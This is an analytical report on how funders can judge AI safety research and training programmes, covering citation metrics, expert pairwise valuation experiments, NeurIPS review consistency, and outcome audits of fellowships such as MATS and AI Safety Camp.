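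The effect also appears in real data. Waltman and van Eck scored 130 research groups at a large European university twice, first with about 250 fields based on journals and then with about 4,000 fields that an algorithm built from citation links. Each time, they calculated the share of a group's papers that were among the 10 per cent most cited in their field. The two sets of results correlated strongly, at 0.87, but the share changed by more than 5 percentage points for about one group in seven. Results for larger units, such as whole faculties, changed less. Haunschild and colleagues similarly compared six ways of defining fields, using 256,743 papers, mainly in chemistry and related sciences. They sorted the papers into four classes, from poorly to outstandingly cited, and 18 per cent of them changed class between two of the systems, one based on journals and one on citation links.

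AI safety organisations are small and work across several disciplines, so their citation scores are probably among the less stable. The available categories also fit them poorly. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) lists the topics in OpenAlex's artificial intelligence subfield, which include adversarial robustness, AI law and intellectual property, and AI in cancer detection. An analyst who used that subfield as the reference would compare a paper on fooling image classifiers and a paper on copyright with the same citation average.

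### Average citation rates and the companies' lead

Safety research appears to be well cited compared with AI research as a whole. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's (ETO) data for 2018 to 2023, the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16. The ratio of 1.75 resembles a normalised citation score, but ETO pooled the years instead of comparing each article with others of the same age. ETO also defines safety broadly, so the ratio is weak evidence about research on AI takeover.

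Average citation counts are also unrepresentative of most articles. In ETO's newer tables, which cover 2019 to 2024, American safety articles average 48.1 citations each. The 1,643 articles (14 per cent) that are in the most cited tenth worldwide for their year average 235.3 and account for about two-thirds of all citations to American safety research. The rest average only about 18. An organisation's average may therefore depend on whether it published one or two highly cited articles.

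In their census of generative AI papers, Strauss and colleagues compared five companies with six leading American universities. To avoid counting a paper several times, they split the credit among its authors, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got half the paper and half its citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the universities. The gap was similar across all generative AI research, where company papers averaged 78 citations (278 for OpenAI) and university papers averaged 22.

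Most of the companies' lead in safety disappears when papers are counted instead of citations, although Google DeepMind still comes first. In ETO's ranking of companies by number of safety articles, OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, which includes IBM and the German engineering company Bosch. They may have published too few papers to qualify, but missing data could also be a reason. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex and had to collect them from the company's website, and ETO notes that some articles in its data lack information about the authors' employers.

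Strauss and colleagues report that their data seem to be missing OpenAI's "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", which has 13,000 citations. All of OpenAI's generative AI research in the census has 17,709 citations, so adding this one paper would raise the total by almost three-quarters. The paper is also the kind of borderline case that Riedel and Steinhardt argued about, since many of the people who cite it are presumably building products rather than studying safety.

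That suggests the companies may lead for reasons other than better safety research. They make the models that other researchers study, and a paper about a famous model has a large audience. Strauss and colleagues suggest that academics may often establish the basic ideas that companies then apply and refine. They also link the companies' lead to their focus on alignment and on testing models before release, whereas universities get more of the citations for work on ethics and bias. In AI research generally, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) associates funding from large technology companies with more citations but also greater insularity, which is a reason not to treat those citations as the independent judgment of the whole field.

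### The case for citations and the standard cautions

Mikolaj Kniejski, who has proposed a charity-style evaluator for AI safety organisations, defends citations as a good proxy for a paper's impact because they are easy to count and reflect how much other researchers engage with it. Kniejski argues that this engagement is closely tied to the paper's effect unless somebody makes a separate effort to bring the paper to decision-makers. Kniejski also considers it extremely valuable to interest the wider machine learning community in safety, and citations show whether an organisation is doing so. Kniejski offered this view with "a grain of salt" and did not know how to treat governance.

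The argument is strongest for research whose users are other researchers, such as a new interpretability method. It is weaker for a policy memo or an incident investigation, which is meant for officials or companies that can act on it without citing it. Even in technical research, a much-cited preprint may have had many readers but few who checked it. *An alignment journal features and policies*, a plan for a peer-reviewed journal, says that informally published safety research often gets no deep expert review unless it is extremely popular.

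Evidence from other sciences gives modest support for using citations. According to Waltman and van Eck's literature review, normalised citation scores correlate moderately with expert committees' judgements of whole research programmes and departments in the natural sciences. The evidence is weaker for single papers. The inventors of one normalised score described it as well correlated with expert opinion, but a later study called the correlation "only low to medium". Citations are therefore safer for comparing large bodies of work than for choosing between two papers or two small teams, as many grantmakers must.

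Citation counts also take years to accumulate. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) counts citations over the first three years after publication and leaves out newer papers. The same rule would currently exclude all papers from 2024 or later, which make up nine-tenths of the safety papers in the conference tracker.

The Leiden Manifesto is a well-known statement on research metrics that five specialists, including Waltman, published in 2015. As Haunschild and colleagues note, it recommends field-normalised scores over raw citation counts. It also says that numbers should support expert judgement, not replace it, and that evaluators should measure research against its own mission. For an organisation whose mission is to reduce the risk from AI, citations are at most a means to that end.

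The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which a group of journal editors and publishers began drafting in 2012, mainly opposes judging a paper by the journal it appeared in. It advises funders and employers not to use journal-based figures, such as a journal's average citation rate, as a substitute for assessing individual articles or scientists. Acceptance at a prestigious conference plays much the same role in machine learning, so a donor who counts NeurIPS papers makes a similar mistake. The declaration also asks evaluators to consider datasets and software alongside papers, as well as influence on policy and practice. To assess that influence, evaluators need to ask the people who use the research.

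## Asking experts to put numbers on research: two experiments from 2022

Donors can also ask experts how much a piece of research is worth. Experts usually answer in words, so it is hard to tell whether two people who call a project "very valuable" mean the same thing. In 2022, Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which works on forecasting and estimation, ran two small experiments in which researchers had to answer in numbers.

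### Comparing 15 documents in pairs

For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (March 2022), Sempere asked six researchers from effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, to value 15 documents. Each researcher spent one to two hours on this. The documents ranged from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's "The Mathematical Theory of Communication", which founded information theory, and included *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. Sempere hoped the researchers' answers would agree enough to define a unit of research value. Forecasters could then have predicted how the group would rate a new project, and funders could have paid for it accordingly.

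An app showed each person two documents at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. Comparing two documents is easier than valuing one alone, and *A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics* traces the idea to Thurstone in 1927. The app chose the pairs with a standard sorting method, so nobody had to compare all 105 possible pairs, and nobody could end up ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A.

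To turn the answers into values, Sempere gave one paper, "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law", a value of 1. Every other document was then connected to that paper by several chains of comparisons, and each chain gave its own estimate. In Sempere's worked example, there are three chains from document B to the reference paper:

- B is worth 3 times X, X is worth twice Y, and Y is worth 10 times the reference paper, so B is worth 3 × 2 × 10 = 60.
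- B is worth 5 times N, and N is worth 4 times the reference paper, so B is worth 5 × 4 = 20.
- B is 25 times as valuable as the reference paper in a direct comparison, so B is worth 25.

Sempere combined these with a geometric mean, which multiplies the three numbers and takes the cube root: ∛(60 × 20 × 25) ≈ 31. This suits ratios, because an answer ten times too high and one ten times too low cancel out. In an ordinary average, the high answer would dominate. Sempere used the geometric mean again to combine the six people's values.

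The six experts ranked the documents in similar orders, with a few exceptions. Linch Zhang rated one of Zhang's own forum posts higher than the others did, and another lower. The experts disagreed much more about how far apart the documents were in value. Fin Moorhouse's values covered 5.1 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, which made the top document worth about 126,000 times the bottom one. Gavin Leech's covered 12.6 orders of magnitude, a ratio of about 4 trillion. The average was 7.6.

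Leech defended such ratios in the comments by multiplying three guesses. Compared with *Superintelligence*, a short wiki entry on the list had 100,000 times fewer readers, covered a subject at least 1,000 times less important, and made 1,000 times fewer new points, for a combined difference of 11 orders of magnitude. Another commenter cited an argument that charities in the same field probably differ in cost-effectiveness by less than a factor of five. Both could be right, since the charity figure accounts for cost and a book costs far more to produce than a wiki entry. But multiplying the guesses also compounds any errors in them.

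People also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin rated document M as worth 2 times L, L as worth 100 times K, and K as worth 2 times J, which makes M worth 400 times J. Asked to compare M and J directly, Yagudin said 33. Leech tried to be consistent and mostly succeeded, but one pair of documents still came out either 10 or 50,000 times apart, depending on which comparisons were used.

### The statistics of pairwise comparison

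Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, reanalysed the answers with a model that treats these contradictions as measurement error:

reported ratio = (value of A ÷ value of B) × error

Taking logarithms turns this into a subtraction:

log(reported ratio) = log(value of A) − log(value of B) + log(error)

This is an ordinary linear regression, which finds the set of values that best fits all of a person's answers. The size of the remaining errors shows how inconsistent the person was. For five of the six people, a typical answer differed from the fit by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. For Leech the factor was about 9, but it fell to 2.4 when Moss removed four unusual answers.

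Moss also measured how far the six agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and was impressed by the result of 0.70. Individual pairs ranged from 0.91 for Leech and Yagudin to 0.40 for Leech and Moorhouse. However, this kind of score rises when the items are very different, and almost anyone would put Shannon's paper above a forum comment. There would be few such easy comparisons among ten plausible grant proposals, so experts would probably agree less about them.

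The values remained very uncertain. Based on Leech's answers alone, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Shannon's paper ran from about 135 to 150,000 times the value of the reference paper. With all six people's answers, it ran from 44 to 10,740. Moss suspected that the wording of the question was part of the problem. The value of Shannon's paper depends on how soon somebody else would have invented information theory, and some of the six may have allowed for this while others did not. Sempere acknowledged that some participants had been unsure what "value" meant. Zhang objected that the impact of research often depends on a specific event, such as a funder making a better decision because of one report, and that it takes a lot of thought to form any view of how likely that event was.

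Sempere suggested that participants revise their answers to make them more consistent, but Moss advised against aiming for consistency. If people work out each answer from earlier ones instead of judging it afresh, the extra comparisons add little information and may spread an early mistake. Moss would rather let people contradict themselves and average out the errors statistically.

Averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. Sempere therefore thought the experiment could be read either as noise reduction or as "garbage in, garbage out". Sempere also guessed that EA funders would be just as inconsistent, but did not test any.

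### Nine AI safety grants

In September, Sempere tried again with more closely related items in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022). The items were all nine grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had made in 2018 to reduce risk from AI. They included $1,145,000 for safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, $400,000 for AI policy seminars at the Wilson Center in Washington, and $429,770 for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI. Four of the earlier participants returned, and Daniel Filan and an anonymous researcher joined them.

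Sempere defined the question more carefully this time, asking participants to estimate the counterfactual value of each grant, given what they knew four years later. A grant could be worth less than the project it funded, because a good project might have found the money elsewhere.

Participants first compared the grants using two methods. One was the app, which now accepted ranges, so a participant could give a 90 per cent interval, such as one grant being "1 to 10" times as valuable as another. The other was a tree of comparisons. Participants compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, then compared the reference grants with one year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. One participant guessed that such a year reduced existential risk by 0.03 per cent. After seeing both sets of results, participants divided about 100 points among the grants. About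 a month later, they discussed their disagreements for an hour and divided the points again.

The two methods often gave incompatible answers, even for the same person and grant. For example, the app might give a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 100, and the tree one of 500 to 1,000. When two intervals don't overlap, at least one must exclude the true value. If people's 90 per cent intervals contained the true value 90 per cent of the time, the two would fail to overlap at most one time in five. Sempere was very surprised by how often they didn't overlap and thought that most of the ranges were too narrow.

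Unclear instructions may also have led participants with identical beliefs to enter very different numbers. Suppose a participant thought a line of research had an 80 per cent chance of being useless and a 20 per cent chance of being valuable. One commenter pointed out that this person could either multiply the whole estimate by 0.2 and report a narrow range, or report a wide range with most of the probability near zero.

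Many participants assigned most of the value to a single grant. Before the discussion, one gave the Oxford grant 71 of the 100 points, 3.3 times as many as the next grant. Participants considered several grants almost worthless and disagreed about whether some had done harm. Sempere had found a similar concentration in 2020, when he worked alone to rate a colleague's projects in "Quality Adjusted Research Papers" for *An experiment to evaluate the value of one researcher's work*. In those ratings, one software tool was worth more than everything else combined. If value is this concentrated, a funder gains more from identifying the best grant than from ranking the others correctly.

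The ratings also depended on what the raters could see. In one recorded answer, a rater valued a fellowship for AI researchers at 100 to 1,000 times as much as the Wilson Center seminars, partly because the seminars had no visible output. That may be correct, but an official could learn something at a seminar without producing any visible output.

After the discussion, the participants' estimates were mostly compatible. For one grant, the narrowest of the six intervals was 48 to 90, the widest was 0.1 to 1,000, and one ran from below zero to 54. Sempere noted that all six overlap, but they do so only between 48 and 54, and the widest would overlap with almost any estimate.

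### Accuracy or social pressure

Sempere considered the convergence weak evidence that the estimates were accurate. The estimates may have converged because the participants learned the same facts. Sempere cited Aumann's agreement theorem, which says that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot keep disagreeing once they know each other's conclusions. Leech had proposed a discussion after the March experiment for a similar reason, since one person rarely knows every relevant fact about a piece of research. But Leech added that discussion would not help if some participants were more persuasive, more easily led or of higher status than others. People might also defer to whoever knows most about each grant, which would improve the estimates if the group chose the right person.

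Social pressure is hard to rule out in the experiment, because Sempere picked friends and trusted colleagues as participants and gave them a briefing that included some of Sempere's own opinions of the grants. Some participants complained about the opinions, while others found them useful. Sempere was not very worried, reasoning that anchoring on an accurate number does little harm. A commenter replied that Sempere would naturally think so, since the opinions were Sempere's own.

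The participants were not very impressed either. One thought the estimates had converged because people used common sense when moving points between grants, and that the pairwise comparisons had contributed nothing. Another called the results mediocre and everyone's numbers questionable, because most participants had never had to make such estimates before.

Readers also found errors in the published table. The combined estimate for the AI fellowship had a lower bound of −73, although no participant had gone below −2.4. One participant's range for the same grant was 250 to 320, but their median was 35. Sempere had also reported means before the discussion and medians after it. Means and medians can be far apart for lopsided estimates like these, so the switch may explain part of the apparent change.

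Research on grant panels suggests that discussion usually brings people's judgements closer together, whether or not it makes them more accurate. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites studies in which reviewers' scores converged after discussion, but the funding outcome changed for only 10 to 13 per cent of proposals. Earlier studies described in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that discussion reduced disagreement within a panel without making the final score more reliable, so members of a panel may agree with each other and still reach a different score from another panel. Sempere proposed testing for this by having a separate group or a trusted person value the same grants independently.

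Sempere estimated that the experiment took only 20 to 40 hours in total, and that 0.5 to 2 full-time staff could evaluate every EA grant made in a year, or about 300 to 1,000 grants. Sempere recommended the method for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements. For important decisions, Sempere preferred to estimate each step between a grant and its effect, and made a rough attempt at this for the Oxford group, now the Centre for the Governance of AI.

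### When two committees judge the same papers

Peer reviewers have an easier task than Sempere's participants, because they judge whether a paper is good rather than how much it changed the world, and most have had more practice. The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested how much reviewers agree by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment and analysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported on a larger one from 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

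| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The committees agreed on about three-quarters of the papers, mostly by rejecting them. If NeurIPS had run the process again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed. Random decisions at the 2021 acceptance rate would have changed 77 per cent, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by much. They agreed even less about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists.

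For 24 papers in 2021, every member of one committee wanted to accept the paper and every member of the other wanted to reject it, so even unanimity within one committee didn't guarantee that the other would agree.

Afterwards, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the other committee's reviews to the people who had overseen the disputed papers. Of those who replied, 48 per cent said the paper was borderline, 45 per cent stood by their own committee's decision, and 7 per cent thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. In a separate survey, even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better.

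This matters for anyone who counts conference papers. Suppose a small safety group submits 16 papers and NeurIPS accepts four. At the 2021 rates, a second round of reviews would also lead to about four acceptances on average, though any number from two to five would be normal. Only about two of the original four papers would be accepted again. This noise largely averages out over the thousands of papers in a census of the whole field, but not over one small group's submissions.

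Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to the reviewers' scores. After correcting for some reviewers being stricter than others, they estimated that about half of the variation in scores reflected quality that reviewers saw in common, and the rest reflected individual reviewers' opinions of particular papers. They did not conclude that conferences should aim for perfect agreement. Two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would always agree, but they would also make the same mistakes.

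Cortes and Lawrence checked the reviewers' judgments against the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak (0.22), and one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Citations are a poor proxy for impact, and the accepted papers had a narrow range of scores, which tends to hide a correlation. Still, the result suggests that donors should trust experts more when they rule out bad proposals than when they rank good ones.

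Reviewers of grant proposals also disagree, and replacing those who disagree most would not help much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders in *Why do reviewers disagree*. Only 3.1 per cent of the variation in disagreement came from stable habits of particular reviewers, and much more depended on the application. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Adding reviewers improves reliability, but slowly. Based on the agreement levels in earlier studies, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach the usual standard of good reliability. AI safety has too few grantmakers to meet that standard for most of its grants.

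### Direct evaluation and eigen-evaluation

More reviewers would make a group's opinion more stable, but reviewers also need a basis for their opinions. Ruby (2024), in *How do we know that good research is good*, distinguishes between two. One is *direct evaluation*, in which people see that research achieves its goal. Ruby's examples include work on orbital mechanics, which is good because it correctly predicts the paths of satellites. Nobody can yet evaluate research on aligning superintelligent AI this way, so any judgement of its usefulness is a prediction.

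So the field relies on what Ruby calls *eigen-evaluation*, in which research is good if respected researchers think it is good, and researchers gain respect by producing good research. This can give a definite answer even though it sounds circular. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, worked similarly, giving a link more weight if it came from a page that itself had many important links pointing to it.

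In a hypothetical field of three researchers, each starts with a third of the total influence. Ana divides her support equally between Ben and Chloe, Ben divides his equally between Ana and Chloe, and Chloe gives all of hers to Ana. Each person's new influence is the sum of the support they receive, weighted by each giver's current influence.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
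| After one round | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Final | 4/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 |

After one round, Ana's opinion counts three times as much as Ben's. The numbers eventually settle at values that another round wouldn't change. Mathematicians call such a set of values an eigenvector, which explains the name. The calculation's only information about whether anyone's research works comes from the three researchers' opinions. Chloe's vote for Ana adds evidence if she has read Ana's papers and checked the arguments, but a vote based on Ana's influence increases that influence without adding any evidence.

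Ruby thinks eigen-evaluation may be the best available system, but that it gets worse as people rely more on popularity and on each other's opinions. One commenter objected that this leaves out a better option, giving reasons and arguing about them. If a group of people multiply 67 by 23 in their heads, they will soon agree on the answer, and anyone who doubts it can ask for the working, so nobody's reputation matters. Ruby accepted the example but doubted it applied to anything as complicated as alignment research. The commenter replied that argument was exactly what would work in alignment, and that people rely on reputation because the problem is hard and partial results are difficult to judge. The commenter considered this a failure rather than a reasonable substitute.

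The commenter is right that arguments can carry evidence that reputation cannot. But a donor who cannot follow the arguments has to trust somebody who can, and will probably choose that person by reputation. Sempere's September experiment had the same problem on a small scale, because participants may have changed their numbers after hearing good reasons or because they trusted the person speaking, and we cannot tell which from the final numbers. A record of each participant's reasons before and after the discussion would have helped to distinguish the two.

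AI reviewers could make expert comparison much cheaper, but they may also learn the field's existing preferences. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes a system in which AI agents compared conference papers in pairs. The system was better than ordinary ratings at identifying papers that later attracted many citations, though predicting citations is not the same as evaluating the research directly. There was also some evidence that it favoured established institutions.

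Newcomers suffer most if reputation replaces argument. Ruby points out that an unknown inventor could prove a heavier-than-air machine would fly by flying it, but an unknown alignment researcher with an unusual idea has to persuade people who already have influence. Early researchers also competed with fewer people for attention, so equally good work may now take much longer to be noticed. This gives new researchers a reason to work on whatever is already popular.

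## Judging training programmes by the careers and papers that follow

Donors have put at least $70 million into fellowships, bootcamps and other programmes that train newcomers to AI safety. Donors and directors judge these programmes mainly by the jobs participants take and the papers they publish. Both are fairly easy to find out, but it is much harder to know what the same people would have done without the programme, especially since the programmes try to pick people who will do well.

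### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, used AI to search the public pages of 17 programmes for information about their results, then compared every figure with the original.

| What a programme could publish | Programmes that did, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Results for any comparison group | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
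| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

A comparison group could consist of rejected applicants, similar people who never applied, or applicants who lost a lottery for places. The programmes that mentioned their counterfactual impact had only asked participants to estimate it. Yet according to Thomas-Walters, all 17 programmes reject most applicants, score them numerically and keep their contact details, so they already have most of what they need for a comparison.

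Some headline figures are hard to interpret even as descriptions. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses and has raised $35 million, states that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". It does not define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted. LASR Labs, a research programme, tells potential applicants that 90 per cent of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security, but it has not published an impact report. Several organisations gave different figures in different places. Thomas-Walters thought this was probably an innocent result of updating them.

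Thomas-Walters also argued that the best-funded programmes share the fewest details. The main example was AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and was the only one of the 17 programmes to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Ryan Kidd, the director of the MATS fellowship, replied that the camp had probably commissioned the assessment because its fundraising was going badly, while better-funded programmes had less reason to. Kidd added that MATS has the most money and tries to share a lot of data. Thomas-Walters had called MATS one of the most transparent programmes in the audit, so the link between money and secrecy looks weak.

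The audit's more important criticism concerns job placements. A placement adds a researcher to the field only if the participant would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have found somebody equally good. Surveys of participants can give some evidence on the first condition, but evaluators have to ask employers about the second, and none of the 17 had published anything on it. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, when they hire an alumnus, who else was in the final round and what they would have done if the alumnus had not applied.

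### Selection and improvement at MATS

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. It received 72 usable responses, a rate of 46 per cent. Of these alumni, 49 per cent had a job or internship in alignment or control and another 29 per cent did alignment research independently, a total of 78 per cent. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36 per cent, if none of those who did not reply worked on alignment, to about 90 per cent, if all of them did.

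MATS also asked about publications. About two-thirds of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong, and 78 per cent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS combined the two answers, which makes its effect hard to estimate. Suppose half of these people meant "possibly" and, on average, put the chance that they would not have published at 20 per cent, while the other half meant "probably" and put it at 70 per cent. MATS would then be responsible for about 35 per cent of the publications, less than half the headline figure. Ten per cent said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14 per cent said by one to six months, and 8 per cent said it had made the work much better.

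Thomas-Walters also pointed out that 30 per cent of the alumni said they would have come for nothing. MATS paid participants $4,800 a month in the summer of 2023. Thomas-Walters argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have found their way into alignment research without help, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting this as the effect of its training. The answer can also be read more favourably, because somebody who would give up two months' pay for a programme presumably expects to gain a lot from it, and a keen person may still need a mentor.

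MATS gathered better evidence on this by asking a later group what they would otherwise have done in the winter of 2023–24. It reports that 24 per cent might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, 13 per cent might have done so with one, and 21 per cent might have worked outside alignment at a technology company. Participants could choose several answers, so the groups may overlap. Still, a sizeable minority thought they might have done alignment research anyway, mostly with less supervision.

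A programme that teaches nothing can look excellent if it selects well. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 100 of them will become safety researchers whatever happens. If the programme gives 40 of its 50 places to people from this group, 80 per cent of its alumni will become researchers, compared with about 6 per cent of the applicants it rejected (60 of 950). Even comparing alumni with all rejected applicants would therefore make the programme look very effective.

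This also makes comparisons of placement rates between programmes misleading. One commenter on AI Safety Camp recalled that the camp admitted about 80 per cent of applicants in 2018, while MATS admitted about 3 per cent in 2023. MATS would probably have the better placement rate even if both taught equally well.

MATS (2026) describes a newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, in an unsigned working analysis that looks partly machine-written. The 123 respondents chose to take part and, according to the analysis, were mostly engaged and successful alumni. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills can make someone a better researcher, but a stronger CV or a reference may only help an alumnus get a job ahead of another good candidate, which need not benefit the field.

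Publication records don't depend on who answers a survey, but they take time to build up. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026), another part of the same analysis, found that 76 per cent of the fellows tracked from the sixth cohort had at least one publication, compared with 14 per cent from the ninth. The sixth cohort had about two years to publish and the ninth about six months, so these figures don't show whether the programme had become worse.

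### What a new researcher costs at AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a project with a mentor. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, from January 2024, tried to estimate how many researchers the camp had added to the field and at what cost. The camp's organisers commissioned it, and two of Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were former participants. Arb therefore gave the investigation to Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp. One of the organisers later agreed that people should treat the result with some caution.

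Holton's team looked up 101 participants from three online camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published something afterwards, not counting the camp project itself. The team removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left 8 people, or 7.9 per cent of the 101, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

They also ran a survey, but only 24 people answered, about a tenth of everyone who had ever taken part. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. That is 17 per cent of respondents, but only 1.6 per cent of all participants if the camp had no such effect on anyone who did not answer. Holton settled on a range of 5 to 10 per cent, with 70 per cent confidence, and assumed about 100 participants a year.

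| Annual budget | Cost per new researcher if 10% convert | Cost per new researcher if 5% convert |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

Arb Research's main estimate was $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, which leaves out the best and worst of the four combinations. It calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund paid about $53,000 for a year of a newcomer's training and about $80,000 for a year of a researcher's work. The camp looks cheap compared with either, but at the survey's lowest rate, 1.6 per cent, each new researcher would cost roughly $37,000 to $187,000.

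Arb's main caveat, which applies to all of these figures, is that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so those who seemed to change direction after it "may not have needed AISC to break into AIS research". Removing experienced researchers from the count does not solve this, because an inexperienced person may also have been on the way into the field. Arb also did not try to judge the quality of the new researchers' work, and it assumed that more safety research is good. Some commenters converted the cost into quality-adjusted research years, which requires additional assumptions about careers.

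The achievements of different programmes also shouldn't be added together, because more than one programme may count the same result. In MATS's survey, one alumnus wrote that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS. Arb's survey respondents named Apollo among the projects that grew out of contacts made at AI Safety Camp, and the camp's organisers count two of Apollo's founders as alumni. Apollo may have needed both programmes, but a donor who credits each with the whole organisation counts it twice. Individuals can be counted more than once too. A commenter on Arb Research started at AI Safety Camp, took an introductory course at the same time and then went through MATS, so all three programmes could count that person as a success.

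### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposed the *regression discontinuity design* as a cheap way to separate the effects of training from those of selection. It works where people get into a programme by scoring above a cutoff. Applicants just above the cutoff are probably much like those just below it, except that only the first group took part. If the two groups' later careers differ sharply, the programme is the likely reason. Researchers have used the method to study early-career grants and a start-up accelerator.

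The quantity of interest is the size of the jump at the cutoff:

effect = expected outcome just above the cutoff − expected outcome just below it

In an invented example, a programme admits everyone who scores 70 or more, and equally many people fall into each score band.

| Application score | Admitted | Working in AI safety 18 months later |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | No | 20% |
| 60–69 | No | 35% |
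| 70–79 | Yes | 55% |
| 80–89 | Yes | 70% |

The average success rate is 62.5 per cent among those admitted and 27.5 per cent among those rejected, which suggests an effect of 35 percentage points. Comparing only the two middle bands reduces this to 20 points. But applicants in these two bands still differ in ability, since on each side of the cutoff the success rate rises by 15 percentage points for every ten points on the application. To allow for this, the analyst extends both trends to a score of exactly 70. The lower trend reaches 42.5 per cent there and the upper one 47.5, so the programme's effect at the cutoff is 5 points.

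Thomas-Walters suggested using full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome and publications as a secondary one. Researchers could find both on public pages such as LinkedIn, without a survey. Programmes would need the applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use old application scores for this.

The method may be harder to apply than the proposal suggests, because not every programme has one clear cutoff. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and roughly the top 600 by a combined score reached the last stage (MATS, 2026). Applicants just above that cutoff gained little, because mentors almost never chose the lowest scorers among the 600. Admission depended mainly on each mentor's own ranked list, so an evaluator would have to combine many small cutoffs, each with only a few people near it. Rejected applicants may also join another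 fellowship, in which case the comparison measures the benefit of MATS over that fellowship rather than over no programme.

The other obstacle is that cohorts are small. Thomas-Walters put them at 60 people for MATS, 30 for the training programme ARENA and 12 to 16 for LASR Labs. MATS has since grown and made about 120 offers for the summer of 2026, with 63 more applicants on a waiting list. Suppose an evaluator compares those 63 with the 63 lowest-ranked people who got in, and finds that 45 per cent of the waiting list and 60 per cent of the admitted group later work in AI safety. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this 15-point difference runs from about −2 to 32, so the programme might have had no effect. The evaluator would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of this size. A full discontinuity analysis would need more,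 because it also has to estimate the two trends.

Thomas-Walters therefore recommended pooling several programmes, although readers could learn little about any one programme from the resulting average. A commenter from the Centre for Effective Altruism worried that people would read an inconclusive study as proof that the programmes do not work. Another commenter feared that a programme could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the results were favourable. Publishing the outcome definitions and the planned analysis before anyone sees the data would make such selective publication harder.

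### How well selectors can judge newcomers

The design depends on people near the cutoff being hard to tell apart. As evidence that they are, Thomas-Walters cited data from *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (Chan, 2023), an essay that encourages newcomers not to take rejection too seriously. The data come from an anonymous senior researcher who listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already cared about AI safety. The researcher estimated, out of 10, how promising each person had seemed at the time and how promising they seemed now.

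The ratings rose by only 0.05 on average, so the first impressions had been neither too generous nor too harsh overall. Individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37. If they followed a bell curve, about a third of the people moved up or down by more than 1.37 points, which is a lot when most ratings lay between 5 and 8. The researcher had first thought the two people who now seemed most promising were "somewhat above average" and "below average".

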